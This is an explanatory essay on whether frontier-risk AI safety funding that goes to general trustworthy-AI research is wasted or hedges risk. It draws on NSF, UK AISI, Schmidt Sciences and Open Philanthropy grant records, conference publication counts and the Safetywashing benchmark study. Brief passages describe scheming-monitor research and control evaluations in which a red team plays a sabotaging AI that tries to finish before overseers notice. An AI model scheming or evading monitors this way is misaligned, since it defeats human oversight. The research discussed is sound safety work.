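# Does spending frontier-risk money on mainstream trustworthy-AI research waste it or hedge it?

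## What is frontier-risk funding, and when has it drifted?

Frontier-risk funding is money that foundations, governments and companies give to reduce catastrophic or existential risks from the most capable AI systems. Trustworthy-AI research is broader and covers the reliability, robustness, fairness, privacy, explainability and accountability of AI systems in general, including small ones that nobody expects to cause a disaster. Some frontier-risk money pays for this research. Critics regard that as a waste of scarce funds. Others regard it as insurance against being wrong about the danger, and think the research is worth having either way.

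### The risk, and who pays to reduce it

California's *SB 53*, which became law in September 2025, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

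Fifty casualties is a low threshold compared with the harms many people in this field worry about. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, focused on avoiding human extinction, partly because it gives technical researchers a more concrete target than "global catastrophe." They also argued that an AI system could conceivably threaten human survival without reaching human-level intelligence.

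Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a prominent funder among foundations. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, with a January 2026 deadline, invited projects that help mitigate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, with typical grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year. EA Funds, a grantmaker from the effective altruism movement, has a new Transformative AI Fund with much the same primary focus. It expects most of its early-stage grants to achieve little and an occasional big success to make up for the rest.

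Governments also fund frontier-risk research. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a state body, runs the Alignment Project, which funds work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and that 60 won grants. The British government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, published on 20 February 2026, put the fund at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The other backers listed in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* include Canadian and Australian public bodies, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and several philanthropies. AISI had planned another round for summer 2026, but now thinks it is unlikely to run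 a similar programme this year.

AI companies also act through a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million for 11 recipients working on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agent evaluation, and synthetic content.

When funders pool money like this, it is harder to tell why any one grant was made. A cloud provider and a philanthropist can back the same call for different reasons. So can a general science agency and Open Philanthropy, as in the US Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme.

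### What the research looks like

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is revising its widely used account of trustworthiness, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), which lists seven characteristics. A trustworthy system does its job reliably, endangers nobody, withstands attacks and mishaps, is transparent enough for someone to be held accountable for what it does, gives results people can understand, protects privacy, and treats people fairly by controlling harmful bias. Reliability here means performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Robustness means maintaining that performance when circumstances vary, including in unanticipated uses.

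A model might read chest X-rays well at the hospital that supplied its training data but badly at another, because the scanners differ. Finding and fixing the cause is an ordinary trustworthy-AI project. It might save lives, and it would be worth funding even if no AI system ever posed a large-scale threat.

A clear example of a frontier-risk project, from the AI Safety Fund's list, is the research organisation Apollo Research's work on "black box scheming monitors" for AI agents. An agent that schemes pursues a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate, and a black-box monitor has to catch this from the agent's outward behaviour alone. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a call for proposals in technical AI safety, describes one way to test such a monitor, called a control evaluation. A blue team builds a system in which AI agents do useful work under supervision. A red team plays the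 untrustworthy AI and writes a policy for sabotaging the work, and it usually has to complete the sabotage before the blue team notices. Open Philanthropy acknowledges that the same tests have some use against hackers who slip malicious instructions to an agent, but its main interest is in models that turn against their developers with no hacker involved.

A *targeted grant* pays for work that the funder chose because it bears directly on catastrophic risk from advanced AI. A *broad grant* pays for general reliability or trustworthy-AI research, regardless of how much it bears on catastrophic risk. A targeted grant would normally fund the control evaluation, and a broad grant would normally fund the X-ray study.

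Many projects are harder to classify. One of AISI's 60 grants went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford for work on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training. It is hard to predict which of many possible solutions today's optimisers will reach. Silverstein's method makes the outcome follow a known probability distribution, so developers might be able to anticipate it and steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions. The team will also test whether a related change to the model's architecture speeds up training and improves performance, which any machine-learning funder might support. Whether this project counts as targeted depends on how strong one thinks its link to misalignment is, which can't be judged from the topic alone.

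### Drift, and two things that resemble it

Frontier-risk funding has drifted when it goes to work that people would have chosen for other reasons and that has only a weak connection to catastrophic risk. Showing drift requires evidence of why the funder gave the money and what the researchers did with it. The programme's name is poor evidence of either. Funding that has drifted can still support useful work.

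A funder who meant to be broad from the start has not drifted. One example is Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit that Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy founded in 2024. Its *SAFE-AI* (2024), a draft research agenda from that September, had safety in its title but expressly excluded catastrophic risk. The programme would not fund research on weapons-related capabilities, cyber capabilities, self-proliferation or the acquisition of resources by AI systems. Its applied strand would instead fund tests of the weaknesses that keep language models out of industries such as education and healthcare, including inaccuracy, hate speech and breaches of privacy. *SAFE-AI* also warned that "AI safety" has no agreed definition, and researchers still dispute how broad it should be. On the draft's own terms, this was never frontier-risk money, so a grant for better benchmarks would not be drift, though a critic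 who had seen the title might suspect it.

The opposite mistake is to see drift where frontier work carries a broad label, and the same funder's later history illustrates it. In February 2025 Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) announced 27 projects on testing and evaluating language models. The recipients included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Arvind Narayanan, co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*. By 2026 the word "safety" had gone from the programme's name. Yet Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, the agenda for that year, has these aims:

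- to characterise and forecast misalignment in frontier systems, meaning cases where a model learns goals that fail its users under pressure or in new conditions;
- to develop measurements and interventions that still work outside the settings in which researchers tested them;
- to oversee AI systems with superhuman capabilities, where no human can directly check the work, and to address risks from many AI systems interacting.

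The agenda leaves out near-term product engineering, generic tests of capability, and research on fairness, accountability and bias unless it ties into those questions. It also excludes some work on frontier risk, namely governance research and direct tests of dangerous weapons-related capabilities that need security clearance. The accompanying call for proposals offered up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to $5 million or more in another. In it, Schmidt Sciences told applicants that reviewers would look for a plausible argument that the work would meaningfully reduce risks from frontier AI.

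Between late 2024 and 2026, the programme's label changed from "safety" to "trustworthy" while its stated content moved towards catastrophic risk, so anyone judging by the label would have got the direction wrong. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also combines the "trustworthy" label with catastrophic risk. Its subtitle includes the phrase "Trustworthy, Reliable and Secure AI Ecosystem", and it has a separate section on loss-of-control risk.

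The programme's actual awards, as opposed to its stated aims, are a mixture. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists, among many others, a project called "Will Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Significantly Improve Safety?", about whether reading a model's written reasoning helps to catch bad behaviour. It also lists "Five Nines of Reliability for AI Agents" (engineers' shorthand for working 99.999% of the time) and a project on privacy in systems of several agents. These last two are in a group of 27, which matches the number of projects Schmidt Sciences announced in 2025, so they probably date from the programme's broader phase. The funder also says it aims both to control risks from frontier AI and to enable its trustworthy deployment. None of this is evidence of drift, but judging the programme would require reading individual awards, including those from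 the 2026 call.

### Waste or hedge

People who call drift a waste argue that few funders will pay to prevent a catastrophe that has not happened, whereas every company that sells an AI product has a reason to make it dependable. A frontier-risk grant for general reliability therefore mostly pays for work that companies or an ordinary science agency would have funded anyway. It may also fund work on the wrong failures. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy asked for research on *competent* violations, in which a model skilfully pursues a goal that its developers tried to forbid. It did not want studies of hallucinations, misunderstandings or honest mistakes, because it expected incompetent failures to "resolve over time" as developers made their models more capable. If that is right, much reliability research addresses a problem that is going away by itself and neglects the one that gets more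 dangerous as models improve. Critch and Krueger warned that such research could also do harm, because techniques that work on present systems but fail on more powerful ones could create a false sense of security.

People who call this spending a hedge point to how little anyone knows about the risk. A hedge is spending that is useful if the funder's main view of the risk is wrong. A funder who backs only one view of the danger may achieve nothing if that view is mistaken, while research that makes medical or financial AI dependable does some good in almost any future. And if the danger is real, ordinary and catastrophic failures may have common causes. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as summarised in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, classes both reliability problems and possible loss of control as malfunctions. Critch and Krueger can also be cited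 in support of this side. They thought that solutions to the safety problems of self-driving cars could help with much stronger systems if the solutions generalise, and that even fairness and accountability could become matters of survival once AI systems have enough influence over the world. Broad grants may also attract capable researchers who would never respond to a call for proposals about human extinction, and some of them may stay in the field.

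### What the two sides would have to settle

Most of this disagreement is about facts, or at least estimates. The most basic is *additionality*, the share of a grant's results that would not have happened without the grant. If a company would have done three quarters of a project regardless, the grant's additionality is 0.25. Some funders raise this directly with applicants. On its *Grants* page, UK AISI tells applicants to its Challenge Fund, which pays £50,000 to £200,000 per project, to offer research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", though applicants have an incentive to say that theirs qualifies. Additionality also varies with the kind of reliability work. Companies have strong reasons to fix a product's visible faults but, as Schmidt Sciences argues, often weaker ones to fund basic safety science whose benefits are diffuse or slow to arrive.

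Then there is *transfer*, the catastrophic-risk reduction that a broad grant achieves per dollar, as a fraction of what a targeted grant achieves. With a transfer of 0.2, five dollars of broad research do as much against catastrophe as one dollar of targeted research. Transfer compares the research results at face value, so additionality has to come in separately:

$$\text{relative effect of a broad dollar} = \text{transfer} \times \frac{\text{additionality of the broad grant}}{\text{additionality of the targeted grant}}$$

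As a hypothetical example, if transfer is 0.2 and additionality is 0.4 for the broad grant and 0.8 for the targeted one, a dollar of the broad grant does a tenth as much to prevent catastrophe as a dollar of the targeted one (0.2 × 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.1). Expecting high transfer relies on the continuity assumption, which is that methods that make present systems reliable also reduce catastrophic risk from much stronger ones. Progress on reliability is easy to overstate because more capable models tend to make fewer mistakes even without safety work. Critics use the term "safetywashing" for presenting general capability gains as safety progress.

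The formula omits two benefits that defenders of broad funding care about. One is the direct value of reliability research to patients, customers and everyone else who depends on AI systems, apart from any effect on catastrophic risk. The other is the number of people who start on a broad grant and go on to frontier-risk work they would not have reached without it.

Even with all these numbers, a funder would still have to decide whether uncertainty justifies a mixed portfolio. If companies and science agencies already spend heavily on reliability, society already has that hedge, and a small frontier-risk fund adds little by funding more of it. The size and timing of the risk also matter. The direct value of reliability research counts for far more if the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand than if it is one in ten. A doctoral student who starts on a broad grant this year will need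 about five years to finish, which is soon enough if the dangerous systems are fifteen years away but too late if they are three.

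## What do grant and publication records show?

Open Philanthropy put $5 million of frontier-risk money into Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme run by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports basic research across the sciences. Open Philanthropy filed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. NSF planned to spend $20 million on the programme over two years, so the grant covered a quarter of that budget if the full $5 million went into it. Anyone can look up much of what the programme went on to fund.

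### What NSF asked for

NSF published its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, in February 2023, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. A learning-enabled system is any system with machine-learning components. NSF's examples came from healthcare, criminal justice, finance, and "autonomous and cyber-physical systems", such as cars and power grids, in which software controls physical equipment. The call also allowed work on general-purpose models that other people might adapt to many uses.

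Applicants had to say in plain English what safety meant for the whole system, list the conditions under which it would hold, and offer a way to check it. Smaller projects could get up to $800,000 over three years. Larger ones could get up to $1.5 million over four years but had to include experiments on an actual learning-enabled system, which suits laboratories that already own a robot or a test car.

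NSF ruled out proposals that would make a system safer mainly by improving its ordinary performance, such as its accuracy on standard tasks. This guards directly against safetywashing. NSF also ruled out research on securing systems against adversaries. A project on how a self-driving car copes with fog could therefore qualify, but not one on stickers that trick the car into misreading a stop sign. On its face, the same rule excluded defences against jailbreaks, the prompts people write to get a language model past its safeguards.

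Parts of the call resemble frontier-risk thinking. NSF's examples of undesirable behaviour include "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to the failure Open Philanthropy asked researchers to study in its own call two years later. NSF also suggested reverse-engineering the internal logic of trained models to find problems that testing from outside would miss. But the programme description refers to extreme events and tail risks only in general terms, without mentioning loss of control or society-wide harm, and no review criterion covered either. Reviewers judged intellectual merit, benefit to society, and the quality of each project's safety and validation plans.

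Open Philanthropy could not correct for this once the proposals came in, because NSF ran the peer review and made every decision. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of its grants, had access to the proposals, the unattributed reviews and the later progress reports.

### What NSF funded

The first round of NSF SLES grants funded 11 projects worth $10.9 million. Two went to members of one robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania (Mallon, December 2023, *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*).

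According to NSF's published descriptions, five of the 11 are about vehicles, robots and other autonomous machines. Princeton's project, for example, would build a supervisor that monitors a self-driving car or home robot and intervenes when it is about to do something unsafe. The University of Virginia's would generate rare but realistic traffic scenarios, find the ones that make driving software fail, and repair the software. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln and Augusta University proposed general methods for assessing safety, and Augusta's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* gives collisions with vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians as the hazards to avoid.

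Another project is about power systems. Two are about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and one at Wisconsin is about detecting inputs unlike anything in a model's training data.

The remaining two concern generative AI. Harvard's project, "A Theoretical Lens on Generative AI Safety: Near and Long Term", aimed to provide mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT will not stray from their intended behaviour. A team from UCLA and the University of Illinois proposed algorithms to verify and enforce constraints on models that generate sequences. In its summary of that project, NSF makes ambitious promises of fewer unexpected failures, less bias and discrimination, and better alignment with human values.

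The second-round awards date from 2024. The best guide to them is the agenda for a February 2025 meeting of the programme's investigators, the ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, which lists 21 short talks by grant-holders. Twelve of the talks match first-round projects by person or institution, and the other nine don't, so those nine almost certainly come from the second round.

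Five of these nine are again about vehicles, robots or other autonomous machines:

- A Purdue project finds and repairs faults in self-driving cars during near-collisions. Its abstract is in CPS-VO's *Whitebox Testing, Debugging, and Repairing for Multi-module Autonomous Vehicles*, an entry in an online archive for research on cyber-physical systems.
- The University of New Hampshire's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place* records an award of $1,499,417, just under the programme's ceiling, for robots that help older people at home.
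- Lindemann (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach for Safe Multi-Agent Systems*, gave autonomous driving, warehouses, wildfire prevention and earthquake recovery as applications.
- A project involving Georgia Tech combines control theory with learning, and its abstract looks ahead to autonomous systems with "embodied intelligence".
- Saisubramanian, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *No Bad Surprises*, proposed to reduce "misalignment" between an agent's norms and the norms its designers expect. Their example of a bad surprise is a self-driving car that swerves dangerously to avoid traffic cones.

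The other four are more varied. The closest to frontier-risk work is Brown's (2025) *High-Confidence Guarantees for Safe Reward and Policy Learning Under Uncertainty*. A system that uses people's feedback to infer what they want may get it wrong. Brown set out to put probabilistic limits on how badly the system could then perform, and to develop "unit tests" for whether its goals match those of its users.

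Han Zhao (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing for Safe Information Localization and Stitching*, works on large pre-trained models. Retraining such a model for a new task changes its parameters, and the difference between the new and old parameters is a "task vector". Researchers can scale several of these vectors and add them to the original model to give it several skills at once:

$$\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_{\text{pre}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \sum_i \alpha_i \tau_i$$

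Here $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the original parameters, $\theta_i$ is the parameters after training on task $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight given to that task. Zhao looks for sparse versions of the vectors, which change only a small part of the model. Such a method might help developers find and edit unsafe information in a frontier model, but it might equally be an efficient way to add capabilities.

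The last two are hard to connect with catastrophe at all. An $800,000 award funded work on graph neural networks, which learn from data about linked items such as bank transactions. In *Illinois team receives NSF grant for safe graph neural networks*, Adams (2024) quotes the project's leader, Hanghang Tong, on fraud detection, where labels are unreliable and fraudsters keep changing their behaviour. In *Long-Term Safety for Human-AI Ecosystem*, Xueru Zhang (2025) studies how people respond to algorithmic decisions over time, for instance by manipulating their data to qualify for welfare.

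| Main subject | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, robots and other autonomous machines | 5 | 5 |
| Power systems | 1 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning in general | 2 | 0 |
| Generative or large pre-trained models | 2 | 1 |
| Learning and checking goals from human feedback | 0 | 1 |
| Other machine learning | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 9 |

On a strict reading, 4 of these 20 projects have a subject close to frontier risk: the three on generative or large models, and Brown's. A more generous reader would also count the two on reinforcement learning, which developers also use to train frontier models, and Wisconsin's work on unfamiliar inputs, for a total of seven. If all the awards were the same size, these four to seven projects would have received between $1 million and $1.75 million of Open Philanthropy's $5 million. It is harder to tell whether they reduced any catastrophic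 risk.

### Drift, or what the call requested?

The projects NSF funded roughly matched what it had asked for. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of the investigators' meeting organised by Rajeev Alur of the University of Pennsylvania, describes the safety of autonomous systems for control and robotics as "the catalyst" for the programme. It says most of the investigators come from control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods, the use of mathematical proof to check software and hardware. People with that training had been working on safe robots and vehicles for years, so they were well placed to win a competition for end-to-end guarantees.

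The organisers also invited researchers in machine-learning theory and language processing, apparently because they wanted other perspectives. One of the four working groups discussed attacks on language models and AI agents, a subject close to what the 2023 call had excluded. Participants still discussed catastrophe mostly in engineering terms. They agreed that the same action could be a minor inconvenience in one setting and a "catastrophic failure" in another, and their example of harm at scale was a fleet of autonomous vehicles that all make the same unsafe choice.

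It would be unfair to accuse NSF of diverting the money, because it never undertook to reduce catastrophic risk from frontier models and its reviewers did not ignore the stated criteria to favour robotics projects. Even so, if Open Philanthropy gave the $5 million to reduce catastrophic risk, much of it drifted from that purpose, mostly when the partners settled the terms of the call, before anyone had applied.

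The heading a funder files a grant under is weak evidence of its motive. NSF's call also aimed to build a community of safety researchers, and Open Philanthropy may have cared more about getting an established agency and its grantees interested in safety than about any particular project. If so, the right test is what the grantees did later in their careers, and a list of project titles is very little evidence of that.

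Award lists also omit rejected proposals, which is their most serious remaining limitation. If only a handful of applicants proposed work on frontier models, the programme's awards reflect who applied, and different reviewers would have changed little. If NSF received 50 such proposals and rejected 47, its review process filtered them out. The public list would be the same in both cases. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures had access to the proposals and reviews, so they are among the few who could tell which happened.

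Titles and abstracts are also partly salesmanship. The Georgia Tech abstract, in CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, repeats whole sentences from NSF's call almost word for word. The main change to one sentence, about the limits of testing on a fixed dataset, is from "high-stakes" environments to "complex" ones. This practice is common and not improper, but it makes an abstract better evidence of what the applicant thought NSF wanted than of what the laboratory would do.

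Research can also move away from the topic in a grant's title. A University of Delaware project on self-driving cars is probably a tenth second-round award, since its leader, Xi Peng, presented a poster on it at the investigators' meeting. The Deep-REAL laboratory's page for the project, *Safe Learning-enable System for Autonomous Vehicle*, lists five papers, only one of which has driving in its title. The others are about explaining image models and detecting their failures, and one is called "Why Is There a Tumor?" Work on making a model give correct reasons for its answers could be more relevant to frontier systems than the grant's title suggests, or it could be ordinary medical imaging research. Someone would have to read the papers to find out. Harvard's project is another example. Its talk at the meeting was on the impossibility of strong watermarking, a result about whether hidden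 marks in AI-generated content can survive attempts to remove them.

### Two British calls

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has run both a broad grant call and a narrow one, which allows a rough comparison within one funder. For the broad call, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, the institute asked in *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* for research on the wider risks to society of deploying AI, "beyond the capabilities of individual models". In *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, it told applicants that the field draws on both research into AI's effects on people and safety science within engineering.

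The UK AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* reports 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 each, chosen from more than 300 applications. Over 150 outside reviewers cut the applications to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute made the final choice. The project titles cover the oversight of language models in clinics, disinformation during security incidents, AI agents in judicial decisions, and the privacy risks of AI that can work out where a photograph was taken. The institute also mentions training union workers about AI risks.

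Four of the 20 are about how AI agents behave: one on agents that operate a computer, one on agents in telecoms networks, and two on cooperation and competition between agents. A fifth, at Oxford, is about how AI should make hard choices, and the institute describes its theme as safer and more aligned decisions. So a quarter of the list has a fairly visible link to frontier risk, within the 20–35% range for the NSF awards.

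The narrow call was the Alignment Project. Granted AI, a grants directory, says it offers up to £1 million per project for research on preventing dangerous behaviour in advanced AI through better alignment, oversight and monitoring. Griffin (2026) reports in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* that the 60 winners came from eight countries and from fields as varied as mathematics, economics and cognitive science. One winner was "Scientist AI", a project of LawZero, the nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded. If the whole £27 million went to these 60 teams, the average grant was £450,000, more than twice the maximum under the broad call.

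Roughly 7% of applicants succeeded in each competition, but the funded projects differed in subject matter, as the calls would lead one to expect. The AI Safety Fund's grants also reflect its narrow requests. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they include a California Institute of Technology project on detecting biological threats that mimic known proteins. The comparison is loose, because the calls also differed in their applicants, reviewers and budgets. Still, it suggests that a donor who worries about drift should spend most of its effort on the wording of the call. The AISI had the final say on its broad programme, a power Open Philanthropy never had at NSF, and still ended up with a broad list of projects. Narrow wording doesn't guarantee relevance, though, since the Stanford project on optimisers won its grant under the Alignment Project.

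### Frontier safety at the big conferences

Grant lists cover only what particular funders paid for. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, covered all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 onwards by the three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The count excludes NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. An AI model read each title and abstract and put the paper in one of four classes: frontier safety and misalignment; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities.

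The model classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as frontier safety. The share rose from 0.3% (9 papers) in 2019 to 1.5% in 2023, then to 4.2% in 2024, 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% (999 papers) in 2026.

The post gives yearly figures only for this class, so it doesn't show whether reliability and fairness research shrank, held steady or grew even faster over the same period. It would be worth working this out from the underlying data, which are public. A critic who thinks general reliability research is crowding out frontier work needs the ratio between the two, which could rise or fall even as frontier safety's share grows.

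The frontier-safety class also covers more than its name suggests. Its largest subjects are interpretability, with 657 papers, and training models to behave as intended, with 457. Adversarial robustness and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) together account for another 584, a quarter of the total, and much of that research would be useful even to a company that only wanted a dependable product. Scheming and deception account for 34 papers, and AI control for nine.

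Those numbers are small partly because the count omits workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where much frontier-safety research appears. It also omits the robotics, control and transport conferences where many of NSF's grantees would naturally send their work.

The model also didn't score papers for their relevance to catastrophe, though it did rate how central safety was to each one. According to the post, AI models are poor judges of relevance to existential risk, human judges sometimes contradict each other, and the boundary between safety and work on reliability and fairness is "inherently fuzzy". *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), an analysis of 3,550 papers from AI safety and AI ethics, treats the problems that span the two fields as a promising area for collaboration. A paper on one of those problems could reasonably go in either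 class. Because the model saw only titles and abstracts, some of the growth since 2023 may come from researchers describing familiar work in the language of safety. The rise from 0.3% to 8.3% is too large for this relabelling to explain all of it, but relabelling could explain a noticeable part.

The post also searched the papers' affiliations and acknowledgements for a list of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, 5 of the 9 frontier-safety papers had such a connection. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available did, or about 16%. This is a lower bound because the search missed an estimated 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would barely change the result. Dedicated organisations publish far more than they used to, but researchers with no visible tie to them now write most of the papers.

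Open Philanthropy is the philanthropic funder credited most often, in 120 papers over the whole period. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker run by EA Funds, is next with 10. Even so, about 95% of the frontier-safety papers at these conferences do not credit Open Philanthropy. Some of their authors may have got into the subject through a course, a colleague or a grant that the search did not pick up, but a growing amount of research labelled as frontier safety appears without visible support from frontier-risk funders. That complicates the case for both targeted and broad grants, at least in popular subjects such as interpretability.

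## Would reliability work be done without this money?

The waste argument depends on the assumption that companies or science agencies would have paid for most reliability research anyway. If that is true, a broad grant frees their money for something else, probably unrelated to catastrophe. Meanwhile, the targeted project that lost out on the grant may have had no other funder.

The effect of Open Philanthropy's $5 million for the NSF programme depends on what NSF would have done without it, which outsiders can't see. If NSF would have spent $20 million on safe learning-enabled systems anyway, the grant freed $5 million for other NSF research and did nothing for safety. If NSF launched the programme only because a partner offered to share the cost, each dollar from Open Philanthropy led NSF to spend three more on this work.

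### How scarce the money is

Frontier-risk money was far scarcer when Open Philanthropy made that grant. Its grants database shows about $73 million in AI safety grants in 2022, so $5 million was about 7% of a year's total. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the same funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. A $5 million grant would now be about half a percent of its annual total.

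Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest kept by a charitable funding platform, has estimates for 13 funders as of 1 November:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
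| Seven smaller funders | $32m | $138m |
| Total | about $566m | about $1.85bn |

The total has probably about tripled in a year, though the figures are rough. Some money is counted twice because large funders give to smaller ones, and several entries are Manifund's best guesses. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than the funder's own because it adds a second fund for global catastrophic risks. Some of the money also falls outside frontier risk. For example, the OpenAI Foundation's "AI resilience" programme includes the effects of AI on young people.

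With this much money available, the scarcest resource may be the people who decide where it goes. *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars over the next several years but depend on a tiny number of advisers to find and vet projects. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. A recruitment post has reason to stress the shortage, but Manifund found only three publicly named people working on AI resilience at the OpenAI Foundation, against $250 million of expected grants.

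If staff time is the constraint, a broad grant through an agency seems less wasteful than the waste argument implies. Open Philanthropy could place $5 million through NSF without vetting 20 projects itself. Twenty targeted grants of $250,000 would have taken much more staff time.

Safety funding could become scarce again. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported in September that the next wave of safety funding depended on two stock-market listings. Anthropic has since gone public, as Chen (2026) mentions in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*. Chen asks how badly a crash in AI company valuations would hurt safety funders, and suspects that two of the largest, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, are heavily invested in AI. One of his commenters shared an AI model's estimate of a 10% chance that valuations or revenue fall by about 80% within two years,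 and would have guessed higher. Another thought a crash might not matter much, since funding would be worth less if AI had stalled.

### What companies and universities already do

We have no dollar figure for reliability research to compare with these totals. Companies don't report it separately, and science agencies spread it across many programmes. NSF was spending roughly $1 billion a year on computer science when it launched Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, but it is hard to say how much of that went toward making machines more dependable.

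Publications give a rough idea of how much reliability work would be done without this money. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. The researchers used a language model to help classify the papers and counted 1,178 as safety and reliability research. With credit for joint papers split among the institutions involved, such research made up 16% of the companies' output and 12% of the universities'. Both figures include alignment research, which a frontier-risk funder would call targeted.

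So companies do a good deal of this work, but it is harder to establish whether they would do the particular work that a grant pays for. A company can make its models more reliable deliberately, by assigning people to fix faults, or as a by-product of training larger and more capable models. If most reliability gains are by-products, grants for reliability look especially wasteful, because those gains will come even if nobody works on reliability.

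### Does safety rise with capability?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for this by-product by asking which safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is and so could be used for safetywashing.

They started with 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put the scores of 26 chat models into a table $B$ with a row for each model and a column for each test. They rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that no test counted for more because of its units. Then they found the first principal component, $PC_1$, which is the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most. A model's capabilities score is its position along that line:

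$$\text{capabilities score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

This single number accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. Finally, they ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer on the benchmarks, and computed the Spearman correlation between the capabilities ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relation, and −100% means the reverse order.

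In an example with four invented models and two capability tests that agree fairly well, the first principal component weights the tests equally, at $1/\sqrt{2}$ each.

| Model | Maths | Knowledge | Capabilities score | Honesty | Resists jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | −2.10 | 35 | 60 |
| B | 40 | 50 | −0.32 | 55 | 80 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 0.89 | 50 | 50 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 1.53 | 75 | 70 |

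For $n$ models without ties, where $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks, the Spearman correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The four models rank 1, 2, 3 and 4 from least to most capable. In that same order, their honesty ranks are 1, 3, 2 and 4, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the rank correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Their ranks for resisting jailbreaks are 2, 4, 1 and 3, so the squared differences add up to 10 and the correlation is zero. By Ren and colleagues' reasoning, this honesty test is open to safetywashing and the jailbreak test isn't.

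These are their main results for real models:

| Area | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench 78.7%; Chatbot Arena 62.1% |
| Ethics | ETHICS 82.2%; MACHIAVELLI −49.9%; sycophancy −66.8% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA 81.2% |
| Oversight of superhuman systems | GPQA 77.7%; QuALITY 88.8% |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval 33.2%; CrowS-Pairs 28.5%; BBQ, ambiguous questions −37.3%; BBQ, unambiguous questions 76.8% |
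| Calibration | Brier score 95.5%; root-mean-square error 20.1% |
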